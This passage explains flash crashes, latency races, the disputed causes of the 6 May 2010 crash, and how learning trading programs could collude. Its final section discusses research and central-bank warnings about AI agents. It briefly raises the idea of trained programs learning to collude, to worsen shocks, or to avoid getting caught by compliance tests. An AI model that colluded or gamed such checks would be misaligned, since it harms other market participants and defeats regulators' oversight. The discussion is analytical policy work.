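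The same idea may explain why the events multiplied in 2008 and why the ten stocks with the most events were all financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a piece of an aircraft breaks off. Braun and colleagues suggest, less dramatically, that these stocks were less liquid. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. In the typical order books that Braun and colleagues compared, Goldman's had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled.

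Henrichs and colleagues go further and say that interactions among algorithms do not appear to be responsible for these events, but their evidence is too limited to support this. It includes neither the traders' identities nor the full order book, so it cannot rule out that market makers' programs cancelled orders because they were reacting to one another. They also argue that the pattern barely changed between 2007 and 2021, although programs took over most of the trading. But trading within a fraction of a second may already have been almost entirely automated in 2007, in which case the comparison is a weak test of Johnson's claim.

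### Recovery

Henrichs and colleagues measured recovery by the share of the original move that the price later reversed. If a stock falls from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.80, its recovery ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 is a full recovery, and a negative ratio means the price kept moving in the same direction.

Immediately after most events, the price stayed at its new extreme, though in a few cases it recovered after a single trade. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was mostly clear whether the price would return almost fully or only partly. In 2021, prices recovered less well from spikes than from crashes, perhaps because traders in a rising market were content to keep buying at the higher price, though Henrichs and colleagues did not test this.

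Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2007–2008 data. After one trade, about 25 per cent of events had recovered by at least 80 per cent. Within 100 trades, fewer than 40 per cent had recovered completely, and about 30 per cent had recovered by less than a fifth. An immediate return to the old price suggests an accident in the order book. A lasting change is harder to interpret, because the order may have reflected information its sender had. These events therefore probably do not all have the same cause, and the name "mini flash crash", which many of these researchers use, is misleading for those that never reversed.

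### Races in microseconds

Much faster interactions happen all day without noticeably moving prices. Whenever an offer goes stale, other firms race to trade against it before the market maker can cancel it. Economists call the profit from winning such races latency arbitrage.

Ordinary order-book data contain only the winner's trade or cancellation, so a race looks like any other event. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used exchange message data, which also include failed attempts. According to NBER's digest of the paper, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering all FTSE 350 stocks over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

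In each of the hundred largest of those stocks, a race took place about once a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, in which time light travels at most 3 kilometres. The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds is at least 65,000 times as long. Aquilina and colleagues found that races accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume, a substantial part of the market.

No person can follow a race as it happens or intervene by hand, but researchers can explain races in detail afterwards if the records include the failed attempts. Such records are hard to get. Johnson (2017) complained in *To slow, or not to slow?* that microsecond data were too expensive for most academic researchers, just as regulators were deciding whether exchanges could deliberately delay orders.

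In Johnson's example from the oil company Suncor, three batches of delayed price reports appeared on the market-wide feed within half a second, and the price began to behave differently a few milliseconds after each one. Johnson thinks programs that relied on this slower feed wrongly treated each batch as a burst of new activity and traded on it. This is a single case, and the evidence shows only that the price changes followed the reports, but nobody could have found such an interaction in data recorded to the nearest second.

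### Do high-frequency traders steady prices?

Many economists think that high-frequency traders make markets work better, and Golub and colleagues summarise several studies of ordinary trading that support this view. Hendershott and Riordan found that algorithmic traders in Germany's 30 largest stocks were more likely to quote the best price when spreads were wide, so they supplied liquidity when it was expensive. Brogaard's 2010 study of 120 Nasdaq stocks found that high-frequency traders offered the best prices for much of the day and reduced volatility. But they added only a quarter as much depth to the order book as other traders did, so a large order would exhaust their offers sooner.

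Results of this kind may not hold during extreme moves. The events that Golub and colleagues studied each occurred in a single stock and lasted 413 milliseconds on average. At 14 a day, they add up to about six seconds, while thousands of stocks each trade for six and a half hours. A trader could supply liquidity almost all the time and withdraw it during those six seconds without affecting the averages.

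Golub and colleagues therefore compared the minute before each event with the minute after. The average spread between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges grew from 0.24 to 0.58 per cent of the share price, and it was still wide when the minute ended. In 38 per cent of events, the best displayed offers disappeared without anyone trading against them. The researchers inferred that the owners had cancelled these offers faster than the public feed could report.

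They call this strong evidence that high-frequency trading harms liquidity, but their data do not identify the traders. One would also expect any careful market maker to widen the spread after a price shock. Gregg Berman, an SEC official, said in 2011 that sudden withdrawals by market makers did not generally cause such events. The 38 per cent figure is compatible with his statement, since in most cases somebody did trade against the displayed offers.

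The races complicate the dispute because market makers widen their spreads, even when prices are calm, to cover the losses they expect. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage acts as a tax of about half a basis point, or £5 on a £100,000 trade, and that a market design without it would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. The sums at stake come to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of all race wins and losses. These findings are compatible with the favourable studies, because high-frequency trading could have narrowed spreads overall while races keep them wider than they need to be.

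How well these traders absorb a shock may also depend on how many stocks it hits. A firm that can keep buying as one stock falls may not have the capital to do so in many at once. Most ultrafast events affect one stock at a time. In Braun and colleagues' data, about 91 per cent of the seconds with any event had only one. But at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, eight crashes occurred within one second in the stocks of six energy companies, across several exchanges.

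## How well can a market crash be explained afterwards?

People cannot react to a price move that lasts 25 milliseconds, but they can study the records for years afterwards. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best test of how much such study can explain. Regulators, economists, the exchange and prosecutors have examined it, some with records that outsiders cannot get. They largely agree on what happened in each minute but still disagree about what caused it.

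### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. A contract gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, and in May 2010 it was worth a little over $50,000. Large investors use it to hedge, because selling futures is quicker than selling hundreds of stocks. Its closest equivalent in the stock market is SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

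Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who simultaneously sold SPY or individual stocks, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

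At about 2:42 the decline accelerated, and the E-mini lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of its depth that morning. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb.

The most extreme prices in some individual stocks came after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, while somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. These prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to quote something, so they placed these quotes too far from the market price to expect anyone to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most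 prices were nearly back to normal.

### One large sale

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings on 18 May, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The findings mentioned a firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51, but the regulators accepted that it was hedging. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Reuters had already named the firm as Waddell & Reed, which would neither confirm nor deny it.

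The CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, and centred its explanation on this sale. The selling program simply aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next.

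This rule works if high volume means many willing buyers. On 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders trading the same contracts with each other. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster.

The report also compared the sale on 6 May with one of similar size that the same firm had made within the previous year. The firm had made the earlier sale partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the method of selling mattered a good deal, although the market was also calmer during the earlier sale.

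Readers drew opposite conclusions from the report. In *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, WatersTechnology expressed disappointment that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and he listed nervous markets and vanishing liquidity before mentioning the sale. The report partly supports both readings, since it described a fragile market and then a trigger.

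The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected the next day, pointing out that the sale was 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and that the firm made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the firm did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but its figures are consistent with the regulators'. According to the official report, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000 sold during the recovery.

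Even the 5 per cent figure is compatible with a program that aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the old volume is only 4.5 per cent of the new. More importantly, a share of total sales is a poor measure of pressure on the price when traders are reselling the same contracts every few seconds. The pressure depends on how many contracts someone had to end up holding. The exchange's better argument is that the program kept selling at full size while prices recovered, which would be surprising if its selling had been enough to cause the crash. A defender of the official account can reply that buyers had returned by then.

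### Evidence from individual accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues could tell who ended up with the contracts, because the exchange's confidential records identified the account on each side of every trade. They identified intermediaries among the 15,000 accounts by how the accounts traded on the three days before the crash. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days, have an end-of-day net position that averaged no more than 5 per cent of its volume, and stay close to that position minute by minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Because they classified accounts using earlier days, an account's trading during the crash could not affect its label.

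The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and they could probably hold more because they were selling shares against the futures. Before the pause, the selling program had sold about the same number of contracts as this difference. This is the strongest evidence for the official account, and it largely answers the exchange's point about percentages.

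The study examined whether high-frequency traders made the crash worse by comparing changes in each group's holdings every second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, while market makers did the opposite. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern during the crash, but market makers did not. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further as they sold.

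In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it". The version published in 2017 emphasises that these traders' trading pattern stayed the same. Both statements can be true. Selling quickly into a fall is fairly harmless when the order book is full but may do real damage when it is nearly empty, so a firm could truthfully say that it did nothing unusual that afternoon even if it contributed to the crash.

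The study makes no causal claims, because holdings and prices affect each other within the same second. The official report drew on an early version of the study, so the study doesn't independently confirm the report. The records also contain only completed trades, a limitation that became very important five years later.

### The break between markets

According to the official report, arbitrageurs transmitted the selling in Chicago to the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash: A cautionary tale about highly fragmented markets*, argue that the crash was possible because arbitrage between the markets broke down. Normally an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and quickly resells in another, so the seller in effect reaches buyers in other markets too. Without arbitrage, as Menkveld (2017) explains, "a large seller only meets local buyers", and there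 may be few of them.

Their evidence is the price gap between markets for nearly the same thing. When the gap was widest, E-minis were on offer for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, according to Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Anyone who bought $1 million of E-minis and sold $1 million of SPY would have locked in more than $10,000 before costs. The gap stayed open even though firms race for profits in microseconds, so the arbitrageurs had presumably either stopped trading or stopped believing the prices.

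Menkveld and Yueshen also had the selling firm's trading records. These show that half the firm's orders were market orders, which trade immediately, whereas Nanex had argued that none of its orders would do so. The records also suggest that the firm was a victim of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the crash cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale.

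This account and the official one can both be right if arbitrageurs passed the selling on at first and withdrew later. In the official account, the sale was too fast for the market to absorb, while Menkveld and Yueshen hold that the market could have absorbed more of it if arbitrage had been working. The order of events somewhat supports their view, because price gaps opened before the crash and the stocks that showed them first also crashed first. But a rise in volatility could have produced both the gaps and the crash, and they call the evidence "suggestive" in their abstract. Yueshen hopes that a measure of such gaps could warn investors three to ten minutes ahead, but one crash can't show how often the warning would be false.

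Arbitrageurs may have stopped because of the late New York Stock Exchange data that made many firms' programs pause. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found that reports of SPY trades on the market-wide feed also began to run late, at almost the moment the crash started. A firm that noticed this would have had good reason to distrust a gap between SPY and the futures. Nanex's theory, as Benefits Canada describes it, is that the New York delay made the exchange's prices look slightly higher than those elsewhere, which attracted a rush of sell orders and drew liquidity away from other exchanges.

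The late reports also make the recovery harder to explain. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as late, as the rules required, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. CME Group and many others credit the five-second pause in Chicago, but it had occurred so shortly before the labelling began that the timing alone doesn't show which of the two caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work "preliminary and tenuous", since the delay may have been just a symptom of very heavy trading.

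### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to it. They alleged spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to the charges, Sarao kept large sell orders in the E-mini order book at prices above the best offer, and adjusted them as the market moved so that they would not execute. Other traders would see a large volume of sell orders and might lower their own prices.

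The exchange said in 2010 that it had found no illegal or improper activity in its markets that day, Euromoney's *FX news* reported. After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash, but said it would review any new information.

The earlier studies could easily have missed him. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen the alleged spoofing in their data, because a record of completed trades does not include orders that never execute. The official report did use the order book, but Aldrich and colleagues say that its summary figures do not accurately show the imbalance at issue.

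Aldrich and colleagues bought the exchange's order-book data, which cover ten price levels on each side and give times to the millisecond. They confirmed part of the government's case. In the hour before the crash, sell orders came to heavily outweigh buy orders, but only at prices well away from the best offer. They then tested, on a sample of days, whether price changes follow imbalances that deep in the book. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was tiny.

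Government experts had concluded from their own analysis that such imbalances do significantly affect prices. But both sides measured the average effect of deep orders, and 6 May was a very unusual day. Some firm's program may have treated the deep orders as a warning and withdrawn its bids, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now disprove this. They think the crash probably didn't depend on Sarao, and argue that even if it did, nobody, including him, could have foreseen it.

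Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. The plea establishes that he broke the law, but not how much his orders affected prices on 6 May. His case is also compatible with the earlier explanations. If his orders had deterred some buyers, the large sale would have met fewer buy orders, but it would still have been necessary to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market produces a flash crash without any spoofing. The risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to long-term investors. The simulation shows that the official explanation is sufficient to produce a crash of this kind, but not that the real crash happened that way. Aldrich and colleagues say that other models might also fit the data.

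Other market falls give some support for blaming large sales. Kyle and Obizhaeva list cases in which investigators or the press later identified a big seller, including the crash of 1987 and the plunge of January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling off a rogue trader's positions. However, people look for a big seller after a crash and rarely on a quiet day. A fair test would also count the large sales that passed without trouble, such as Waddell & Reed's earlier one.

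### Treasuries, sterling and the volatility index

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government bonds, probably the most liquid in the world, had a flash crash in reverse. Between 9:33 and 9:45 am, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, so its price jumped and fell back. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news came out during those twelve minutes.

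Five US agencies published a joint staff report in July 2015, nine months later. Their staff had trade and order records that identified the participants, from the main futures exchange and the main electronic platforms. They could see that banks widened their spreads or withdrew, and that high-speed trading firms stayed in the market but offered smaller quantities. They found no single cause and no counterpart to Waddell & Reed, although they had looked for one in records at least as good as those for 2010.

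Investigators of the sterling crash had much less data. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar and quickly recovered much of the loss. Currency trading happens on many private platforms and directly between banks, and no authority holds a complete record of it. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) relied on data from some of the platforms and on conversations with market participants. Its report, published three months later, concluded that several factors had combined. The crash came at a time of day when few people trade sterling, and the staff on duty had less experience of that market. Banks had to sell pounds to hedge options they had sold, and stop-loss orders added to the selling as the price fell.

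The market turmoil of Monday 5 August 2024 was easier to explain, because the most alarming number, the VIX, came from a published formula. The VIX is an index of how volatile investors expect the S&P 500 to be, calculated from option prices. After a sharp fall in Japanese shares, it rose from 23.39 at Friday's close to 65.73 before the New York stock market opened on Monday. It had reached such levels only in the crises of 2008 and 2020, but it closed that day at 38.57.

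The formula does not need any trades. Leaving out a small correction, it is

VIX² ∝ Σ (ΔK / K²) × Q(K),

where K is the price at which an option lets its owner buy or sell the index, ΔK is the distance between neighbouring values of K, and Q(K) is the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer for that option. Suppose market makers bid $1 for an option and offer it at $3, so that the midpoint is $2. If they become nervous and raise only the offer, to $9, the midpoint rises to $5 although nobody has paid more than before. If the same thing happened to every option in the formula, the VIX would rise by a factor of √2.5, or about 58 per cent.

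The BIS paper *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* attributed much of the jump to wider quotes of this kind, especially on thinly traded options that pay out only if the market falls a long way. VIX futures, which people were actually trading that morning, rose far less. An earlier BIS bulletin, published about three weeks after the event, described the broader turmoil, in which investors hurried to repay money they had borrowed in yen at low interest rates. The formula explains how wider quotes produced such a high VIX reading, but not why each market maker widened its quotes when it did, which is just as hard to establish as it was in 2010.

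### Missing records and joint causes

Better records could settle some of the disagreement about the Flash Crash. Firms or their programs cancelled bids between 2:42 and 2:45, each relying on a particular data feed. If the firms' logs still exist, they could show whether delayed prices or Sarao's orders made any of them withdraw. Regulators later required a Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in US stocks and options, partly because assembling the evidence for 2010 had taken so long. But a record of orders does not include the reasons for the orders, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts also lack the programs' specifications and cannot rerun the day.

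Even with perfect records, investigators could not answer every question about a crash. Suppose a large sale lowers prices by 5 per cent in a thin market but would not have moved them in a deep one, and the thin market would not have fallen without the sale. Removing either the sale or the thinness would have prevented the whole fall, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage is due to each. A regulator who wants to prevent a repeat can act on either one. A prosecutor or journalist who wants a single culprit will blame the sale if slow selling seems normal, or the thin market if a deep order book does.

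The Treasury report used data that showed who traded, and still found nobody to single out. This is probably more because several causes acted together than because data were missing. It is harder to tell for sterling, because the records that the committee did not have could show a single large seller.

| Event | Duration | First official account | Main data | What is agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
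| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Plunge of about 4 minutes; most prices nearly normal within half an hour | 12 days (preliminary); nearly 5 months (final) | Trades by account; order books; the seller's own records | Heavy selling met a thin market; the roles of broken arbitrage, late data and Sarao remain in dispute |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | 12 minutes | 9 months | Trades and orders with participants identified | Liquidity thinned as trading surged; no single cause |
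| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Minutes | 3 months | Data from some platforms; conversations with participants | Several factors combined at a quiet hour; no single cause |
| VIX, 5 August 2024 | Hours | About 3 weeks | Option quotes and a published formula | Wider quotes exaggerated a real rise in fear |

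## What changes when trading programs learn their own strategies?

The selling program at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash followed a simple rule, which was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute. Investigators disagreed about whether this was a bad rule, but they knew what it was. In reinforcement learning, the programmer chooses only a reward, such as profit, and training produces the rule, called a policy, which assigns an action to every situation the program can distinguish. The programmer may not know what this policy is.

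### Reward and policy

Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a survey of research on AI agents, give the standard objective. The program looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, £1 earned ten steps from now counts as about 60p. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by volatility. A gain of 2 per cent scores 2 when volatility is 1 per cent but only 0.5 when volatility is 4 per cent, so the program takes smaller positions when prices become unsettled. A designer can infer that much from the reward alone.

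The details depend on training. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each combination of a situation s and an action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action. After each step the program revises it:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (R + γ × best entry for the next situation),

where α controls how much one experience counts. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next situation is also 5, the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5.75, or 5.075. The program mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random.

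Anyone with access to the program can print this table after training and see the policy, but the numbers don't show why the program behaves as it does. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which is much harder to read. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

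A firm would find it hard to write down everything a manager wants from a trader. It could instead have a person repeatedly choose between two of the program's proposed actions, and adjust its reward to fit those choices. Hall points out that nobody then knows exactly what the reward is.

### Learned collusion

Sellers collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. People usually need some kind of agreement to do it. Learning programs can reach a similar result when each one simply pursues its own profit, and economists have studied this possibility more closely than any other danger of learned strategies. They measure it with a collusion index:

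(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. If each firm would earn 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, but actually earns 0.32, the index is (0.32 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22), or about 0.83. Profits are then about 45 per cent above the competitive level.

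Those figures are close to the ones in the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a Q-learning program set each firm's price. Each program chose from 15 prices, and its only input was the two prices from the previous period. That made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program kept a table with an entry for each price in each situation, 3,375 in total. After long training, the index was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

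A high index does not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and over the next few periods both prices climbed back to about where they had been. This pattern makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose a price cut raises a firm's profit from 0.32 to 0.40 for one period, and the rival's response reduces it to 0.22 in the next. The firm gains 0.08 and then loses 0.10, or 0.095 after discounting, so it does better to leave its price alone. The researchers could read every entry in both programs' tables, but they needed the experiment to see how the programs behaved together.

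Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the equivalent in a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the 2024 version of which Hall describes. Their simulated programs are speculators with private information about what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily reveals this information through the price, which soon leaves little profit for anyone. The speculators therefore earn more if they all trade cautiously, although each has an incentive to trade more. Under some conditions, the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would.

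They did so in two ways, depending on how much of the price movement was noise. When there was little noise, the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which a program trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then trades heavily for a while, which removes the profit from cheating. This works only if a large price move is good evidence that somebody cheated.

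In noisy markets the programs learned to be too conservative. This can happen because bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 1, while a heavy trade earns either −8 or 10.4 with equal chances, for an average of 1.2. The program starts with the correct estimates, the learning rate α is 0.1, and later rewards don't matter. One loss lowers the estimate for heavy trading to 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.28. The program now prefers cautious trades, so it rarely makes the heavy trades that would correct its estimate. A gain instead raises the estimate to 2.12, but the program then keeps trading heavily, and later losses bring the estimate back down. If all the programs have this bias, they all trade too little and earn high profits, without any threat of punishment.

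The difference matters to a regulator. If one program were forced to deviate, as in the test by Calvano and colleagues, the others should retaliate if they were using a price-trigger strategy, but not if they were merely too cautious. Making prices less informative might stop the triggers from working, but it could also push the programs into the other kind of collusion. An investigator would find no messages between the firms in either case. Both kinds of collusion leave other traders worse off, since Dou and colleagues found that collusion made prices less informative and reduced liquidity.

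It is much less clear how far these results apply to real markets. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods before their strategies stopped changing. At one price a day, 500,000 periods would take almost 1,400 years. At one decision a second they would take about six days, so slow learning is a weaker objection in trading than in retail. But the market would have to stay much the same for those six days, and trading firms change their programs all the time. A firm can avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation, but a strategy learned against simulated rivals may not work against a real competitor that learned differently.

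The simulated markets are also very simple. Calvano's basic market has two firms, fixed demand and the same learning method on both sides. The index fell with a third and a fourth firm, though it stayed well above zero. In a stock market with thousands of participants, one outsider who trades aggressively could take the profits the others leave. But some parts of the market are quite concentrated. For example, six firms dominated London's latency races.

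These experiments show that programs can learn to collude without being instructed to, but not that any trading programs have done so, which would be difficult to establish. Researchers can calculate the competitive and monopoly profits exactly in a simulation because they wrote the market's rules, but in a real market they would have to estimate both, and the index is sensitive to errors. If the competitive profit in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.22, the index would fall from 0.83 to 0.5.

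### Hall's two trading programs

In his speech, Hall discussed collusion together with broader concerns about financial stability. He called the speech an extended thought experiment about two imaginary neural networks, which he named Val and Flo, and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market at the time.

Val estimates what assets are worth and buys those that are too cheap. If it does this better than people, investors will move their money to it and human traders will leave, as Hall saw happen in the race to trade on economic news. Prices would then reflect information more accurately. But Hall thinks such a market could become brittle for two reasons.

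One change is that neural networks can make strange mistakes. In a 2014 experiment, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with very high confidence. A tiny change in prices might turn a "buy" signal into "strong sell". Anyone can see that the network is wrong about the picture, but a trader often could not tell whether the sell signal was an error or a response to something real that people had missed.

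The other is leverage. As more money follows one strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, and a fund has to borrow more to earn the same return. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own and aims to earn £10 million a year. If its strategy earns 2 per cent before borrowing costs, it needs positions worth £500 million. If competition reduces that to 0.5 per cent, it needs £2 billion. A 5 per cent loss on the positions costs £25 million in the first case and all £100 million of the fund's own money in the second.

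Hall had seen something like this as a young trader. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders, did very well in the mid-1990s, and other firms hired mathematicians to look for similar profits. Crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 then nearly destroyed the fund, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. The case supports Hall's worry about uniform strategies and high leverage, but people produced both without neural networks, so AI would add to the danger only if it made strategies more uniform.

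Hall expects AI to make trading strategies less diverse, though he calls this an intuition. People differ partly because each can absorb only some of the available information. Once programs can read everything and the industry settles on the best way to build them, nobody will have much reason to fund a different approach. He concedes that programs with different data, settings and time horizons might be as diverse as human traders, and that AI could well increase diversity at first.

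Flo, a more troubling case, predicts other traders' orders rather than the value of assets. Hall says some high-frequency programs already do this over short periods. A program like Flo could learn to cooperate with similar programs, as Dou's speculators did. It could also learn to worsen shocks if it makes the most money in unstable markets. This part of its policy would not show on a normal day. Human traders can have the same incentive, which is partly why rules against market abuse exist, but a regulator can ask them about their motives or read their messages.

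For this to happen, Flo would need to trade on a large enough scale to move prices, and its training would need to include the effects of its own trades. A program that trains only on recorded prices cannot learn to deepen a crash, because its trades don't change those prices. It would have to learn from live trading or from a simulation in which other programs respond to its trades. Hall recommends testing programs in such simulations. That is sensible, but if a firm continues to train its program there with profit as the only reward, the program could learn the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

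In his other proposals, Hall tries to keep a written rule somewhere in the system. A firm can use deep learning to find trading signals and then build them into a conventional program. Hall understood this to be current practice in 2024. Firms could also train programs to follow the regulator's rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". The firms would then have to check that the program complies and has not just learned to avoid getting caught. If a firm chooses a complex model over a simple one, Hall thinks its managers should be responsible for whatever the complexity causes. They could not excuse a loss by saying that the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it.

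### Herding among AI agents

Hall's concern about uniformity now extends to AI agents, including those built on language models. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed agents that trade and make payments. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she said these agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

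Trading programs can move together without copying one another, like the ten news-driven sellers described earlier. The reward that Aldridge and colleagues describe could cause this, because programs that all cut their positions when volatility rises would tend to sell together, which would raise volatility further. This could happen even if the programs had learned quite different policies, so a regulator who compared their code might wrongly conclude that the market was diverse.

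Firms' trades may also be correlated because the firms share a supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of research on UK financial firms, reports that three companies accounted for 54 per cent of the firms' relationships with providers of AI models. If two funds give the same news story to the same model, they may well get similar advice. However, the 54 per cent covers all uses of AI, and about 31 per cent of the reported systems were in operations and IT. The figure is evidence that firms depend on a few suppliers, but only weak evidence that their trades are correlated.

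Central banks have begun to test whether agents would herd. In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said it was running simulations and scenario analysis. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding. The tests include Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

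The official warnings became more frequent in November 2026. Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall now warned of collusion, higher volatility and a threat to liquidity. He had already raised all three in his 2024 speech.

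The FPC made a similar point about whole systems in its assessment of financial stability that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents at different institutions could amplify volatility by responding to the same information, even if each one does what its owner intended. They could also move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators have less time to respond. The committee judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system, and it wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority.

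On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised concerns about herding among trading models and about self-learning algorithms that manipulate or destabilise markets, according to the Singapore news outlet CNA. He also warned that customers' legitimate AI agents could speed up a bank run. Even without a sophisticated trading strategy, a withdrawal that used to take days could happen in minutes if thousands of savers tell their agents to move money at the first sign of trouble.

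A Federal Reserve report published a few days earlier found that 87 per cent of the contacts it surveyed considered AI a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading programs, because the concerns CNA lists are cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

### How much firms delegate to AI

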